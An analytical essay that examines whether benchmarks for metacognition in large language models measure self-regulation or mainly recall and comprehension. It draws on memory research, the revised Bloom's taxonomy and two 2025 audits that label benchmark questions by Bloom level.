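# Do benchmarks for LLM metacognition measure self-regulation, or mostly recall and comprehension?

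## Metacognition, Bloom's taxonomy and what a benchmark score can show

Metacognition means assessing and regulating one's own thinking. Psychologists took up the term in the 1970s, mainly to study how children and students learn. Since about 2023, computer scientists have also applied it to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually test an LLM with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Critics object that the benchmarks in common use mostly test recall and comprehension, so a high score does not necessarily reflect any self-regulation.

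Suppose a user asks a model how many days 10 March 2028 falls after 20 February. The model counts eight days to the end of February, adds ten, and answers 18. The question, the counting and the answer are all part of the object-level task, which excludes any judgement about the answer. The model may then estimate that 18 has only an even chance of being right, because the count assumed a February of 28 days. Making that estimate is monitoring, which means judging how one's own thinking is going. If the estimate leads the model to work out whether 2028 is a leap year and change its answer to 19, that is control, which means changing what one does because of such a judgement. Declining to answer because of the estimate would also have been control. Regulation is monitoring and control working together.

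Much of the difficulty in testing metacognition is that a model can give the same answer with or without it. A user who sees only the final "19" cannot tell whether the model doubted or checked its work, because a model that had the leap year right from the start would print the same number without doing either.

### Two levels of thinking

The terms "monitoring" and "control" come from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognitive processes into an object level, which does the remembering or calculating, and a meta-level, which holds a running simulation of the object level. The object level has no simulation of the meta-level. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta-level, which updates its simulation. In control, information flows the other way, and the meta-level starts, continues or ends an action at the object level.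 Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

Control yields no information about the object level, so a system that regulates itself also needs a separate monitoring component. Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens described a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle with a subsystem that reports errors but cannot change how the vehicle operates. A script that makes a model redo every answer, good or bad, is control without monitoring, because it changes what the model does without assessing the answer.

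Even when monitoring and control are both present, either can fail, and it is often hard to tell which one did. In a 1988 experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, college students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall everything. They later recalled 49%. The recall score alone does not show whether the students felt sure and were wrong, which would be a failure of monitoring, or had doubts and stopped anyway, which would be a failure of control.

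Monitoring also involves several skills. Nelson and Narens separated retrospective judgements, such as confidence in an answer already given, from three kinds of prediction: how hard an item will be to learn, how well a person will later remember an item they can recall now, and whether they know something they cannot currently recall. In people, these predictions do not correlate strongly with each other. I would not assume they do in a language model, so a test that collects only confidence in finished answers measures only one part of monitoring.

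Researchers cannot observe monitoring directly, and with people they mostly rely on self-reports. Nelson and Narens treated these reports as readings from an imperfect instrument, which researchers should check for distortions as a specialist in optics checks a telescope. A statement such as "I am 90% sure" is then behaviour to compare with actual success. This caution matters even more for LLMs, because they have learned from human text how people express doubt. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports the view that apparent metacognition in these models is only a by-product of imitating such patterns.

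### Knowing about thinking and regulating it

The psychologist Ann Brown, who studied how children learn, divided regulation into stages before, during and after a task. In *Learning, Remembering, and Understanding* (Brown, Bransford and colleagues, 1982), a learner first plans, for example by predicting outcomes and scheduling strategies. While working, the learner monitors, which for Brown includes testing and revising a strategy as well as judging it. Afterwards, the learner evaluates whether the strategy was effective and efficient. For the date question, planning might mean deciding to look up the length of February before counting, and evaluation might mean counting backwards from 10 March to check the result. Brown's monitoring stage is broader than Nelson and Narens's, because they class revising a strategy as control. Their narrower sense is more useful for tests because it separates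 the judgement from the action.

Brown and colleagues also separated regulation from metacognitive knowledge, which is what one knows about thinking, strategies and one's own abilities. This knowledge is fairly stable, and people can often put it into words, though it may be false. Regulation varies more from task to task, and people who do it well may not be able to describe it. Someone may know that leap years cause mistakes in date arithmetic and still forget to check for one. An LLM could write a sound paragraph on the importance of checking and then answer 18 without checking.

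The evidence from children partly supports separating metacognitive knowledge from regulation. Brown and colleagues found that most studies showed only a moderate relation between what children could state about memory and how they performed on memory tasks, though a few newer studies showed a clearer one. The relation may have been weak partly because the studies often gave little reason to expect that the knowledge they asked about would help with the task. Brown and colleagues also thought that knowledge and regulation influence each other, and that attempts to separate them oversimplify. Still, a good score on a quiz about strategies is weak evidence that someone uses them.

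Another experiment in the same work shows how easily one can misread a confidence judgement. Nitsch (1977) taught students six invented words, among them "minge", meaning to gang up on someone. One group met each word in a single setting, such as restaurants, and the other met it in many. Both groups were about equally confident that they had mastered the words, but the second did much better when tested in unfamiliar settings. Brown and colleagues thought it more likely that the first group had correctly judged their mastery for the test they expected than that they had poor metacognition. Their ratings did fall after they took the actual test. Similarly, a model's confidence rating means little unless it is clear what the model is supposed to be confident about.

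Brown and colleagues also complained that it is often hard to separate the metacognitive from the merely cognitive. Reading researchers had begun to apply the label "metacognitive" to ordinary activities such as picking out the important ideas in a text. The LLM literature has the same problem, and Liu and colleagues found no consensus on a definition. Many papers use the word for any reflection on an output followed by a revision, while others use it for a model's assessment of its competence from its internal representations. One stricter definition requires a model to visibly change its strategy when the task changes and the old strategy would fail. As a result, two benchmarks labeled "metacognition" can have little in common.

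### The revised Bloom's taxonomy

The terms "recall" and "comprehension" in the critics' objection come from education. In 1949 Benjamin Bloom, an examinations official at the University of Chicago, began to gather specialists who wanted a common way to classify test questions so that universities could exchange them. They published their taxonomy in 1956, and a group that included David Krathwohl, one of the original authors, published a revision in 2001. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) explains that a learning objective contains a verb for what the student does and a noun for the knowledge involved. The revised taxonomy puts these on separate dimensions of a grid, with six cognitive processes as columns and four types of knowledge as rows, and a question's Bloom level is the column it falls in.

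| Process | What it involves | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieving knowledge from long-term memory | How many days does February have in a leap year? |
| Understand | Working out the meaning of material | Explain in your own words why calendars need leap years. |
| Apply | Carrying out a procedure in a given situation | Use the leap-year rule to decide whether 2100 is a leap year. |
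| Analyze | Breaking material into parts and relating them | Which details in this hotel booking affect the length of the stay? |
| Evaluate | Judging by criteria or standards | This worked solution gives 18 days. Does it contain an error? |
| Create | Combining elements into something new | Design a calendar for a planet whose year lasts 400.25 days. |

The rows start with factual knowledge, such as the length of each month. Conceptual knowledge is about how facts fit together, such as how the calendar year relates to the Earth's orbit. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, like counting the days between two dates. The revision added metacognitive knowledge, which covers strategies, the demands of different tasks, and oneself, such as knowing that one tends to overlook leap years.

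The columns run roughly from simple to complex, but Krathwohl notes that they overlap. Explaining something, which counts as Understand, can be more complex than carrying out a routine procedure, which counts as Apply. A Bloom level also doesn't measure difficulty. A question about an obscure date is a Remember question even if few people can answer it.

The metacognitive row is the wrong place to look for self-regulation because it covers only knowledge of strategies, not their use, as Paul Pintrich explains in a companion article to Krathwohl's. Monitoring and control belong with the processes, especially checking, which is part of Evaluate, and planning and generating, which are part of Create. Naming three ways to check a calculation therefore falls in the metacognitive row and the Remember column, and a memorised list would be enough. In Krathwohl's worked example, a teacher asks students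 to edit editorials that they and their classmates have written. Conversely, Krathwohl places this task under Evaluate and conceptual knowledge, and leaves the metacognitive row empty for the whole teaching unit, even though the students are correcting their own work.

The Evaluate column does not isolate self-regulation either, because it covers judging both one's own work and someone else's. In the table's example, the model has to find an error in a solution it did not write. Bloom level and metacognitive demand (how much monitoring or control a task requires for success) are therefore different properties of a question, even if they often go together.

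The complaint that tests emphasize recall is older than language models. Krathwohl reports that when educators used Bloom's original taxonomy to classify teaching objectives and test items, they almost always found a heavy emphasis on recognition and recall. Recent audits have classified LLM benchmark questions in much the same way.

### What a score measures

Psychologists have long had to test things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. They judge these tests by their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) credits the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLMs by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is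 multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

A benchmark presented as a test of self-regulation might consist of 100 date questions and be scored by the number of correct final answers. A model could get 60 right without reconsidering any answer. If its developer then trained a new version on text that lists every leap year of the century, that version might get 85 right, still without reconsidering any answer. The score would rise by 25 points entirely because of better recall, with no improvement in self-regulation.

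Prior knowledge is one of several such confounds that Bean and colleagues describe. A strict answer format is another, because a model can gain points by learning to print "19" instead of "nineteen days". Models may also have seen the test questions during training. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such confounds separately. Here an evaluator could first ask the model which years are leap years, then interpret the main score in light of its answers. They also advise measuring each component of a composite ability separately, which for metacognition would mean at least separate scores for monitoring and control.

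Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts, and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. When an article defined the phenomenon it measured, the definition was contested 47.8% of the time. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, but a few points either way would not change the overall picture. Metacognition has many competing definitions, so benchmarks for it probably have similar problems.

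One possible solution is to use more benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that people care about capabilities rather than scores on any particular test, and that many imperfect tests can together give a better estimate of a capability if researchers analyse the results with formal models of measurement. This helps when the tests have different flaws, but if every test rewards recall, averaging them will mostly produce a more precise measure of recall.

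The question is therefore whether higher scores on benchmarks used to study metacognition reflect better self-regulation or mostly better recall and comprehension. The answer matters to anyone who relies on a model to notice its own errors. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that should say "I don't know" and refer the case to a doctor when the evidence conflicts or key information is missing. A model that has learned more medicine will make fewer mistakes. But the doctor also needs to know whether it will flag the remaining ones, and a model can make far fewer mistakes without getting better at flagging them.

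## The argument that easy questions cannot test self-regulation

In metacognitive prompting, the user tells a language model to reflect in stages before giving its final answer. *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhao, 2023) proposed a prompt with five stages. The model states what the text means, makes a preliminary judgement, reassesses it, makes a final decision and explains it, and rates its confidence from 0 to 100%. In the paper's example, the model has to decide whether a question about the world's most beautiful beaches paraphrases one about the most beautiful beach. It identifies the difference between plural and singular, but decides on reassessment that the questions are paraphrases anyway.

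Wang and Zhao reported that models scored higher with this prompt than with simpler ones. Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, object that the test questions were too basic for the scores to reveal anything about metacognition, and call the practice a "fundamental category error". Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers have mostly tested metacognitive prompting on standard language-understanding benchmarks such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and LexGLUE.
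2. These benchmarks mostly require remembering and understanding, the two lowest Bloom levels.
3. Tasks at those levels do not elicit regulation.
4. Therefore, gains on these benchmarks do not show better regulation.

GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of short English tasks, such as answering a yes/no question about a passage, and LexGLUE is a similar collection for legal texts. Elenjical and colleagues cite an audit of benchmark questions as evidence that these tasks mostly require remembering and understanding. The rest of the argument needs scrutiny even if the audit is right.

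### What the prompting tests were for

Premise 1 describes Wang and Zhao's tests well. They used ten datasets, seven from the three collections that Elenjical and colleagues name and three from BLUE, a biomedical collection with tasks such as picking out the names of chemicals. The premise may not describe the wider field as well. In *MP*, Bai, Cao and colleagues developed another metacognitive prompt, this one for lateral thinking, or solving creative problems that call for an indirect approach. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) mentions research on metacognition that used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and Liu and colleagues cite a test of metacognitive prompting on causal inference. These examples don't refute the premise's "mostly", but they show that the argument covers only part of the evidence.

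Wang and Zhao wanted to improve models' understanding of text, and a benchmark of language understanding is a reasonable way to test that. The charge of a category error would not apply if they had claimed only better understanding, but they also attributed the gains to the model critically evaluating and revising its first judgements. That is a claim about regulation, and the scores alone cannot support it. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the gains might come from verbosity instead. A model that writes more before answering may do better because it has restated the text and laid out the relevant details.

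### Metacognition in memory experiments

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Elenjical and colleagues argue that simple classification and retrieval need only fast, automatic thinking, which psychologists call System 1. They add that a task can test self-correction only if it naturally elicits a detailed reasoning trajectory, a series of intermediate steps toward the answer.

But psychologists have studied metacognition with recall questions for about sixty years. In 1965 Joseph Hart investigated the feeling of knowing, the sense that one has a fact in memory but cannot recall it. Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions from memory. When they could not answer one, they judged whether they would recognise the answer. They then took a multiple-choice test on the questions they had missed, and did better on those whose answers they had expected to recognise than on the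 others. Their feelings of knowing were therefore informative about what was in memory.

To see what this procedure can detect, suppose two participants each recall 60 answers out of 100. Each expects to recognise 20 of the 40 answers they missed, but not the other 20.

| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recalled, out of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Answers recognised, out of the 20 expected | 16 | 10 |
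| Answers recognised, out of the 20 not expected | 4 | 10 |
| Answers recognised, out of all 40 missed | 20 | 20 |

A and B have the same recall and total recognition scores, but only A can tell which of the missing facts are in memory. If the test offers four options per question, guessing would produce about five correct answers in each group of 20. A's four correct answers in the "not expected" group are therefore about what we would expect if A did not know those facts. A benchmark that recorded only the number of correct answers would give A and B the same score.

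Every question in this experiment is a Remember question. Hart measured monitoring by comparing the judgement in the middle with the later result. He could have done the same with logic puzzles, but without the judgements, even the most demanding puzzles would have given him no direct measure of monitoring. Whether a test measures monitoring therefore depends on its protocol, meaning everything around a question that defines the test: the instructions, the permitted responses, the turns and the scoring.

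Research on judgements of learning illustrates the same point. A participant studies pairs of words, such as "candle" and "river", and predicts whether they will later recall "river" on seeing "candle". The experimenter can ask for the prediction straight away, with both words in view, or after a delay, with only "candle" in view. Delayed predictions tend to be more accurate, probably because the participant can test whether they remember "river", which they cannot do while the word is in view. The final test is recall in both cases, so monitoring accuracy changes while the Bloom level stays the same.

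Feelings of knowing can also change independently of recall. High altitude lowers people's feeling-of-knowing ratings without affecting how much they recall, and alcohol reduces recall without affecting the ratings. Although these findings concern how high the ratings are, not how accurate they are, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a recall task involves only recall.

Hart's experiment does not rule out that people judge that they know an answer because the words in the question seem familiar, without any access to the answer itself. Someone who has read a lot about astronomy might expect to recognise the name of any moon, and would often be right. A language model could learn that it usually gets questions about obscure towns wrong, and lower its confidence whenever it sees one. But this problem affects judgements about any kind of question, since a model can also learn that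 it usually gets long mathematics problems wrong.

Recall gives people plenty to control, both in how they study and in how long they search their memory. This matters because a defender of premise 3 could fairly point out that regulation requires control as well as monitoring, and that Hart's participants only reported their judgements. Asked for the fifth dinosaur ever discovered, most people give up at once because they can tell that a search would be useless. Someone with some relevant knowledge will search for longer before giving up. The students in Nelson and Leonesio's experiment controlled their preparation for a recall test by choosing how long to study each item. The American Society for Cell Biology, in *Definitions, Underpinnings, and Benefits*, likewise advises teachers that students use monitoring to control both learning and retrieval.

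Requiring a detailed reasoning trajectory has a similar problem. Deciding to stop searching for the dinosaur may take a second and end in "I don't know", which is a complete act of regulation with almost no trajectory. The model that answered 18 to the date question could have listed every date without checking its count. A written trajectory gives an evaluator more to inspect and may show where a model changed course, but its length is weak evidence of whether the model was monitoring itself.

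### When there is little regulation to observe

Elenjical and colleagues could still reasonably reply that even if easy questions can test self-regulation in principle, they reveal little about it when a model nearly always gets them right. If a model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly, a monitor that approves every answer will be right 97% of the time, and only the three errors can show that it is useless.

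GPT-4 scored 97.1% on one of the GLUE tasks with Wang and Zhao's prompt, which means it made about 17 mistakes on the 600 questions they used. If two models each made 17 mistakes, and one flagged ten of its mistakes while the other flagged seven, the difference could easily be luck. An evaluator would need thousands more questions, or harder ones, to compare how well the two models notice their errors.

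The score may also not depend on how well the model judges its own certainty. On a typical benchmark, the model has to answer every question, and a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. The best policy is then to give the most likely answer, however doubtful. On a yes/no question, a model that gives "yes" a 55% chance and one that gives it a 99% chance should both answer "yes", so they get the same score. If a right answer scored one point, a blank zero and a wrong answer minus three, the first model should leave the question blank.

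Regulation can be more useful on tasks with many steps, which is probably the best reason to prefer the benchmarks that Elenjical and colleagues chose. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the answer, it will solve a 20-step problem only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If it caught and fixed half of its mistakes, its error rate would fall to 1% per step and it would succeed about 82% of the time. On a one-step question, the same correction would raise its score only from 98% to 99%.

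All this supports choosing questions carefully, but none of it depends on their Bloom level. Recall questions can be very hard, and a long multiplication has many steps although it only requires applying a procedure. Whether a doubt is worth acting on depends on the scoring rule. Tasks in the supposedly basic collections can also be hard. With the same prompt, GPT-4 scored only 43.8 out of 100 on a LexGLUE task of assigning topics to European Union laws.

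Easy questions are necessary for testing one part of self-regulation, deciding how much effort to spend. Elenjical and colleagues themselves observe that experts do not reflect deeply on trivial matters and adjust their effort to the difficulty of the task. They built this idea into a controller that uses the same model to label each query "FAST" or "SLOW" before answering it. A test of only hard problems could not distinguish a model that makes this decision well from one that deliberates over everything, because it would include no questions on which further thought is wasted.

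Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim about remembering and understanding. A narrower version is plausible, which is that a test will reveal little regulation when the model finds the questions easy or the rules give it no use for its uncertainty. This version depends on the model as well as the questions, because the same questions, at the same Bloom level, may be hard for a small model and trivial for a larger one.

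The argument is right that gains on these benchmarks do not show better regulation, but a simpler reason is that an accuracy score does not record how the model arrived at its answers. The reassessment stage in Wang and Zhao's prompt may have corrected some wrong judgements, since checking can help even on a task that doesn't require it. The model may also have read the text more carefully the first time. Either would raise the score.

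The same reasoning applies to some of the harder benchmarks. Elenjical and colleagues recommend GSM8K and AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, because solving them takes planning. But a model can also score higher on them by learning more mathematics. There is a stronger case that CorrectBench tests regulation, because they describe it as requiring a model to identify and correct logical inconsistencies. Its advantage comes from making error detection part of the task, which an evaluator could also do with recall questions by giving the model mistaken answers to find and correct.

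### Where Bloom's taxonomy puts regulation

Besides using the taxonomy to identify low-level questions, Elenjical and colleagues use it to describe GSM8K and two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CRUXEval, as "closest to metacognitive knowledge dimensions". They conclude that these benchmarks directly target failures of regulation. That conclusion would make sense if the taxonomy's metacognitive row included control.

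However, the row covers only knowledge, as Pintrich explains in *The Role of Metacognitive Knowledge in Learning, Teaching, and Assessing* (2002). Krathwohl suggests, for instance, that the teacher whose students edited their own editorials could have filled the row by emphasizing the kinds of errors students commonly make in their own writing and how to correct them.

Anderson and Krathwohl (2001), in *A Taxonomy for Learning, Teaching, and Assessing*, the book that set out the revision, describe how the group reached this arrangement. The group debated whether to give metacognition its own dimension, which would have made the table three-dimensional. They also asked whether the category should focus on self-regulation instead of knowledge, in which case it might belong with the cognitive processes. They limited the row to knowledge, partly because they thought regulation already draws on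 all six processes, from Remember to Create, so a separate entry for it among the processes would have been redundant.

This is a problem for premise 3. In the revised taxonomy, regulation involves both remembering and understanding, so the taxonomy is a poor basis for arguing that they leave no room for regulation. In the date question, for example, a model correcting 18 to 19 may have to remember the leap-year rule, understand how it affects the count, apply it to 2028, and evaluate the earlier answer. These steps fall in several columns of the taxonomy, and it would be odd to count only the last as part of self-regulation.

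Metacognitive knowledge and monitoring overlap more than the table suggests. Anderson and Krathwohl include awareness of one's own knowledge level under self-knowledge, which is close to what Hart asked his participants to judge. They also describe a teacher, Mrs. Weinberg, who wants her students to think about what they are doing while they study *Macbeth* and to notice problems as they arise. That sounds like monitoring, but they classify it as metacognitive knowledge. So an evaluator might find some monitoring in this row, though not control.

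The names of the processes can also mislead. Anderson and Krathwohl list "monitoring" as another name for checking, but in their book's sample tasks, students check other people's work by looking for logical flaws in a political advertisement and deciding whether a chemistry report's conclusion follows from its results. Iowa State University's *Revised Bloom's Taxonomy*, a guide for teachers, repeats the list of names, and someone who reads only that list could easily take every checking question for a test of self-monitoring.

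Bloom level and metacognitive demand can therefore vary separately, as these four tasks illustrate:

| | Little need for self-regulation | More need for self-regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Say how many days a week has. | Name the mayors of 50 small towns, with a penalty for each wrong name and the option to pass. |
| Create | Design a calendar for a planet whose year lasts 400.25 days. Any workable design will do. | Design a calendar for the same planet that also keeps step with its two moons, and revise it until all the dates agree. |

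A model that knows Earth's calendar may need no self-regulation for the simpler design task. It can give the planet a 400-day year and add a leap day every fourth year, as the Julian calendar did with a 365-day year. The question about mayors asks only for names, but a model that cannot tell which names it knows will lose points on it. Evidence that a task is higher on Bloom's ladder is therefore not enough to establish that it needs more self-regulation, or vice versa.

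## Audits that sort benchmark questions by Bloom level

Elenjical and colleagues' objection to earlier tests of metacognitive prompting starts from the claim that the questions mostly require remembering and understanding, the two lowest Bloom levels. Two audits from 2025 bear on this claim, and they disagree. In *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) labelled 43 tasks from benchmarks that AI companies report when they release a model, and placed only 12 at those two levels. In *From Remembering to Metacognition*, Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025) had a language model label the questions in 23 benchmarks, and concluded that most of the benchmarks concentrate on those levels. Elenjical and colleagues base their objection on this second audit.

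Both teams found that benchmarks rarely ask a model to create anything or to draw on metacognitive knowledge. That finding is weak evidence about self-regulation, because the metacognitive row of the taxonomy covers knowing about strategies, not using them. The objection depends on the share of questions at the lowest levels of the taxonomy, and the audits conflict on that share.

### Forty-three tasks labelled by people

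Huber and Niklaus chose their benchmarks from the technical reports of six models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. They counted each part of a composite benchmark as a separate task, which gave them 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning puzzles), nine from AGIEval (which draws on exams such as the SAT) and seven standalone benchmarks such as GSM8K. Two annotators with expertise in computer science but no training in education labelled the tasks separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Four language models also labelled 20 questions from each task, and Huber and Niklaus took each model's most common label for each task.

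Their published labels give these totals:

| Level | People | Claude 3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Understand | 11 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Apply | 15 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Analyze | 16 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 15 |
| Evaluate | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Create | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The labellers often disagreed about individual tasks, but each put 11 to 13 of the 43 tasks at the two lowest levels. So by every labeller's count, most of these tasks require more than remembering and understanding. One task says that a concert planned for 1 June 1943 was delayed by a day to today, and asks for yesterday's date. All five labellers chose Apply, which would also suit the question about 10 March 2028.

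Huber and Niklaus measured agreement with weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It gives partial credit for near misses, so confusing Understand with Apply lowers the score less than confusing Remember with Create. The human consensus labels agreed fairly well with the models' labels on cognitive process, with an average kappa of about 0.63, but not on type of knowledge, where the average was only about 0.30.

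Even a label that everyone accepts can be wrong. The people placed only one task under Remember, and all four models gave it the same label. The task asks questions such as how many animals someone has if they have a fish, a bear and a frog. A solver must remember that a frog is an animal, but counting the animals seems closer to Apply, and Huber and Niklaus call the task "simple reading comprehension" elsewhere in the paper.

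The finding that no tasks belong under Evaluate is also doubtful. In one BIG-Bench Hard task, the model must decide whether an argument follows from a set of statements. The human raters labeled this task Analyze, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 labeled it Evaluate, which is how Anderson and Krathwohl classify the similar task about a chemistry report. Another task asks what kind of error a translation contains, which also seems to fit Evaluate. However, both tasks involve checking someone else's work, so relabeling them would not make them tests of self-monitoring.

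Benchmark questions are hard to label partly because, unlike learning objectives, they often have no verb such as "explain" or "design" to indicate the process, so the labeller has to infer what the solver will do. Huber and Niklaus trained a classifier on 21,380 labelled learning objectives, and it did very well on other objectives, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.92. On the benchmark tasks, its agreement with the labels from people and models never exceeded 0.04. For example, it labelled answering questions about a table of penguins as Create.

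Many questions also involve several processes. Working out whether "True and not False" is true requires understanding the operators and then applying them. Huber and Niklaus describe such tasks as falling between two levels. A single label does not record this mix, which is one reason to rate each demand of a question on its own graded scale.

The human raters labeled none of the 43 tasks as metacognitive knowledge, because they judged that a model could solve them all without reflection. GPT-4 applied the label to six, including one on spotting sarcasm. But whether a task needs reflection depends partly on the solver. Huber and Niklaus suggest a more direct test, in which a model predicts how well it will do on a task before attempting it. They knew of no published experiment of this kind in early 2025, but Liu and colleagues now treat self-prediction as one of the main topics in research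 on LLM metacognition.

The choice of benchmarks probably makes recall look rarer than it is. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, appears in all six technical reports but not among the 43 tasks. Huber and Niklaus found that they could not assign one Bloom level to each MMLU subject, because questions within a subject such as college biology can range from recalling a simple fact to reasoning about a complex scenario. TriviaQA, which two of the reports use, also has no label. Adding these benchmarks would surely increase the number of recall questions, but it is unclear by how much.

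BIG-Bench Hard also has a large influence on the totals. It includes three versions of a task about people swapping objects, with three, five or seven objects, and each counts as a separate Apply task. Three similar versions of a logic puzzle count as separate Analyze tasks. If each set of three counted once, the people's share at the two lowest levels would be 12 of 39, or 31% instead of 28%. The overall pattern would not change, but the total of 43 overstates the sample's variety.

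### Twenty-three benchmarks labelled by a model

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem with MMLU by labelling each question separately. Their 23 benchmarks contain almost 250,000 questions. Some of these benchmarks, including GSM8K and AGIEval, also appear in the earlier audit, but many others are large tests of knowledge, such as MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU. The two audits could therefore both be right about their own samples, since Zhang and colleagues' sample contains far more questions that ask for facts.

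Zhang and colleagues present their distributions as radar charts, which show each level's share as a distance from the centre, and give no table of percentages to compare with the 12 of 43. They conclude that remembering and understanding dominate, and that the charts are almost flat for metacognitive knowledge. How much weight this conclusion deserves depends on the quality of the labels, and there are signs of problems with them.

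The prompt for the labelling model, CompassJudger-32B, defined all the categories but gave only one worked example. In that example, a passage states that Paris is the capital of France, and the question asks for the capital of France. The example is labelled Remembering, which the prompt defines as retrieving knowledge from long-term memory, even though the answer is in the passage. A model that follows the example could label other reading questions as recall. In the earlier audit, which gave no example, all four models also labelled DROP, a benchmark of questions about a paragraph, as Remember, while the human labellers chose Understand.

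That confusion would overcount recall and undercount understanding without changing their combined share, but other errors could change that share. For example, on a BIG-Bench Hard task about the colours of objects on a surface, the people chose Apply and all four models again chose Remember.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the Create level with a multiple-choice question that asks what role a teacher is playing when they develop a new class curriculum. The options include a developer of the curriculum and a facilitator of learning. The labelling model chose Create because developing a curriculum involves generating an original plan. But that label describes the teacher's activity, while the person answering only has to recognise a description of it.

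The same problem affects the questions they wrote to fill the gap in metacognitive knowledge. One asks how you would critique your problem-solving plan after getting an incorrect answer. The correct option is to identify which parts of the plan worked and which led to errors, and the wrong ones include blaming the problem for being too difficult. A model can choose correctly without having made a plan or an error. Their labelling prompt defines metacognitive knowledge as including the "regulation of one's own cognition", but this question tests only whether the model can recognize a description of good regulation.

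### Why 90% agreement proves little

A few odd labels among 250,000 would not matter if the rest were accurate. To check the labels' accuracy, Zhang and colleagues compared the labelling model with two other language models and three human experts on 800 sampled questions. They report 90% to 97% agreement, but they counted a label as correct if it was within one level of the comparison label. For example, Understand would count as correct for a question that the experts placed under Remember, Understand or Apply.

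If labels one level apart count as agreement, two labellers who each pick one of the six levels at random would agree 44% of the time, because 16 of the 36 possible pairs either match exactly (six) or are one level apart (ten). Under the same rule, they would agree 63% of the time (10 of 16 pairs) on the four types of knowledge.

Chance agreement is even more likely when most questions belong near the middle of the taxonomy. Someone who labelled all 43 tasks in the earlier audit as Apply, without reading them, would be within one level of the human label on 42 (98%), which is higher than any agreement score Zhang and colleagues report. This labeller would score low on weighted kappa, because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

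The rule also hides the errors that matter most here. If a labeller labelled every Apply task as Understand, each of those labels would still count as correct. In the earlier audit, this would raise the share of tasks at the two lowest levels from 12 of 43 (28%) to 27 of 43 (63%). A large skew towards remembering and understanding could therefore come entirely from errors that the check ignores. No direct evidence shows that this happened, but the reported agreement does not rule it out.

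A training experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides some evidence that questions at different Bloom levels differ. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on higher-level questions raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 81.6% on Analyze questions and from 67.5% to 72.2% on Evaluate questions. Training on lower-level questions produced the best result on Understand, 82.6%, up from 80.8%. This pattern would be surprising if the labels were meaningless. But training on all the levels together lowered accuracy at every level, which is hard to explain if each set teaches a distinct skill. The team also assembled its own questions for the experiment, partly with language models, so the results do little to validate the labels on existing benchmarks.

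### An even spread is not a high level

Zhang and colleagues also calculated four indices of how evenly each benchmark covers the taxonomy. One is Simpson's diversity index, 1 − Σp², where each p is the share of questions in one category. It is the probability that two questions picked at random belong to different categories. A benchmark would score 0 if all its questions fell in one category, whether they were Remember questions that draw on factual knowledge or Create questions that draw on metacognitive knowledge.

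GSM8K has the lowest score of the 23 benchmarks, 0.294, so the squared shares of its categories add up to 0.706. Its largest category must therefore hold between about 82% of the questions, if the rest all fall into one other category (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.705), and about 84%, if the rest are scattered thinly over many (0.84² ≈ 0.706). The index would be the same whichever category was the largest.

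The categories are probably combinations of a process and a type of knowledge. If they were only the six processes, the index could not exceed 5/6 (about 0.833), yet AGIEval scores 0.838 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, scores 0.847. The 24 combinations of six processes and four types of knowledge would allow scores that high.

The best guess for GSM8K's largest category is applying procedural knowledge. The people and all four models in the earlier audit classified GSM8K that way, and Zhang and colleagues give the same label to a similar question among their own examples, which asks for a patient's body mass index. If this category accounts for more than 80% of GSM8K, the benchmark is narrow, but it does not mostly test remembering and understanding.

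Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about the cognitive level of mathematics benchmarks. They write that remembering and understanding, the lowest levels, "take center stage" in mathematics, code and commonsense reasoning. But they also describe a chart that places benchmarks further to the right the higher their cognitive level, and they locate mathematical problems at the bottom right. They are also inconsistent about types of knowledge. In the results section, they report a strong emphasis on procedural and factual knowledge, but in the conclusion they report that factual and conceptual knowledge dominate, with limited emphasis on procedural knowledge.

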